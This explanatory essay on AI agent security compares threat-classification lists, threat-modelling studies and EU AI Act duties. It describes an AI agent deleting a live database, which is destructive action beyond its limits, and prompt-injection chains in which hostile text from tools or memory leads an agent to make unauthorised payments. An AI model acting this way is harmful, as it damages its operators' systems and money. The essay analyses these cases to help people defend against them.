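How people classify an incident can also affect which fix they choose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit agent that deleted a live database as their example of a rogue agent. Wang, Li and Tian blamed the same incident on a sandbox that allowed the agent to write to live systems. A team that accepted the first description might look for a better-behaved model, while a team that accepted the second could remove the agent's write permission the same day.

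Some of the agent list's other examples were not attacks on real victims. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks they list are "not theoretical" and cite EchoLeak for the first one, but EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. It should not be counted in estimates of how often such attacks happen.

The list's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. The tests of Claude and GPT models described earlier suggest the opposite, at least for the strongest models, but they do not show whether a determined attacker now has a harder time.

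### Do people who model threats find them?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students in computer science applied STRIDE. They found just under two valid threats an hour. About a fifth of the threats they listed were wrong, and they missed roughly two-thirds of the actual threats.

The false threats matter less than the missed ones, because a team can discard a false threat after a short discussion. If a second group repeated the work and also missed two-thirds of the threats, the two groups together would still miss about four in nine, assuming their mistakes were independent. Groups with the same training would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same threats.

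The participants were students, so experienced engineers might do better, especially on a system they had built themselves. The study also described only one method, without comparing it with another, so we don't know whether the students would have found fewer threats with no method. Researchers also count missed threats against a list of correct ones, which leaves out any threat that nobody thought of.

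Rock Stevens and colleagues taught a form of threat modelling derived from military planning to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, and reported the results in *The Battle for New York* (2018). Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were regularly using it in their work without further prompting. After 120 days, the defences that participants had designed had blocked 541 unique intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and led to repairs of three weaknesses in public-facing servers.

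The study is unusually valuable because it covers real attacks on a large organisation, but it had no comparison group. The city might have introduced some of the same defences anyway, and other safeguards might have stopped some of the 541 attempts. Stevens and colleagues also could not count the attacks that the staff had not foreseen in their threat models. Their results show that threat modelling can lead to useful defences, but the students' results give reason to doubt that the list of threats behind those defences is close to complete.

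Both studies concerned ordinary computer systems. There is less evidence for the methods adapted to AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI in a sandbox on one chatbot that reads customers' emails, and report that the method correctly identified indirect prompt injection as a critical threat. In 2026 most people who work on AI security would have named that threat without a method. Nobody repeated the test with plain STRIDE, so we can't tell from the case study what the new categories added.

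Its main result, a fall in attack success from 80% to 15%, measures the repairs more than the method that led to them. The detailed figures also look rounded. Each type of attack had 30 attempts, but two of the reported success rates from before the repairs, 75% and 85%, would require 22.5 and 25.5 successes.

Bandara and colleagues automated threat modelling. Three image-reading models each examine a system diagram and list the threats they detect. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the lists, resolves differences between them and writes the final threat model. The team had about 1,200 examples, each a diagram with its threats and remedies. They used two-thirds to train the image-reading models, a sixth for validation and a sixth for testing. One training run took 27 minutes.

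As part of their evaluation, Bandara and colleagues tracked loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the expected ones. Software generated the diagrams, so a low loss means that a model has learned to reproduce answers about artificial systems. To test whether it can identify threats that matter in practice, someone would have to give it diagrams of real systems, drawn before an attack, and check whether it predicted the attack. The three models also learned from the same examples, so if those examples leave out a kind of threat, all three will probably miss it, and the model that compares their lists will find no disagreement about it.

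A more basic limit of tools that read diagrams is that the diagrams can be out of date. The invoice team's January diagram was out of date by July, so no model could have found the theft from it. An AI model with access to the company's settings and logs would be more useful if it could trace real invoices as the team did, but faster and more often.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties relevant to two of the three threats, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that companies use to select job applicants or decide who receives credit. An assistant that proposes payments to suppliers is probably not classed as high-risk.

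Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check may add little if both people compare the same pair of blurred photographs.

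Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison their training data or the ready-made models they build on. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. If the invoice assistant were high-risk, this would apply to its monthly retraining.

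Neither article deals directly with authority that grows in small steps. The closest concept in the Act is "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects whether a system still complies with the rules or alters its intended purpose. A provider that makes such a change may need to have the system reassessed. But raising an invoice assistant's payment limit doesn't change its purpose, and each of the five changes between February and June would probably have looked too small to qualify.

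The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text of the Act for its date, because many guides still give the original dates.

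Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may improve the record of incidents, though not much for those involving agents. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) discusses this duty alongside the rise of excessive agency and observes that the duty addresses a different problem. When an agent misuses access that its owner granted, the maker may have no flaw to report.

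### Do lists reward box-ticking?

OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan notes that auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline. A company that wants to win a contract therefore has good reason to show that it has covered all ten entries, even if it doesn't understand how money or data could leave its own system.

The 2026 edition renumbered the risks, so LLM06, which meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition, now means unbounded consumption, the risk that someone runs up a huge computing bill. If a supplier's questionnaire still has last year's tick beside "LLM06", a reader may think the supplier tested for unbounded consumption when it tested for excessive agency. Respan recommends recording the edition with every result and marking untested risks as untested instead of counting them as passes. The second habit would probably do more good, because a tester who can only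 converse with the system cannot test for some risks, such as poisoned training data.

A more serious objection is that lists treat attacks as separate entries, while real attacks often combine several. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and found that classifications commonly sort threats along one dimension at a time, such as the part of the system affected. This can hide the attacker's route. In their example, hostile text arrives from an outside tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action. A team that looked up each stage separately might judge them all tolerable.

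Baek and colleagues propose describing each threat by the part affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it breaks and the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it. For the July theft, the description would include the supplier records, the email boundary and the loss of integrity. This is better than a single label, but they state that their scheme does not record the order of events or their causes. It would therefore omit the most important fact about the invoice assistant, which is that the company removed the telephone call after letting the assistant change bank details.

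Researchers also test slow attacks less. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had released their code or data, along with 11 benchmarks, most of them from the same studies. The work concentrated on prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Threats that persist, unfold over a long period or involve the people working with an agent received less attention. This finding covers only the studies they selected, but it suggests that a long list of tested attacks can still leave out the kind that took five months to prepare.

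Lists can still help as reminders, which people need if trained students using STRIDE overlook two-thirds of the threats. Ten entries are also few enough for a busy team to read. But a team that starts with the list may stop once every entry has an answer, so the list is more useful after the team has traced its own system, when reading it can only add to what the team has found.

OWASP also stresses in its 2026 guidance that the risks increasingly overlap, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the project. A team can therefore read the entries as possible steps in one attack. For the invoice assistant, the team would ask whether a poisoned record could mislead the clerk, and whether the assistant could then pay without the clerk. This takes longer than checking each of the ten entries separately, but it needs no new method.

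The best reply is that OWASP's main advice does not depend on a complete list. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) quotes Wilson recommending that teams assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits on what it can reach and do. For example, a payment system that refuses to pay unconfirmed accounts will block such a payment whether it results from a poisoned note, a tired clerk's mistake or an attack not yet on any list.

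Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with this advice in principle. In comments to ReversingLabs, Maccherone predicts that most companies will misread it and add another gate or approval step in front of the agent. An agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can inspect it in advance as they would a finished program. Maccherone would prefer systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt, and argues that they need more agency to do this.

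The first half of that argument is convincing, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, but the second half is much weaker for actions nobody can undo. Fast feedback would tell the accounts office that it had paid a thief, but only a day after the payment, and an assistant with the authority to repair its own rules would be a more valuable target for the thief. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth would instead limit what a manipulated model is allowed to reach. This adds no approval step, so it avoids Maccherone's objection, but somebody still has to know the system well enough to decide where to set the limit.
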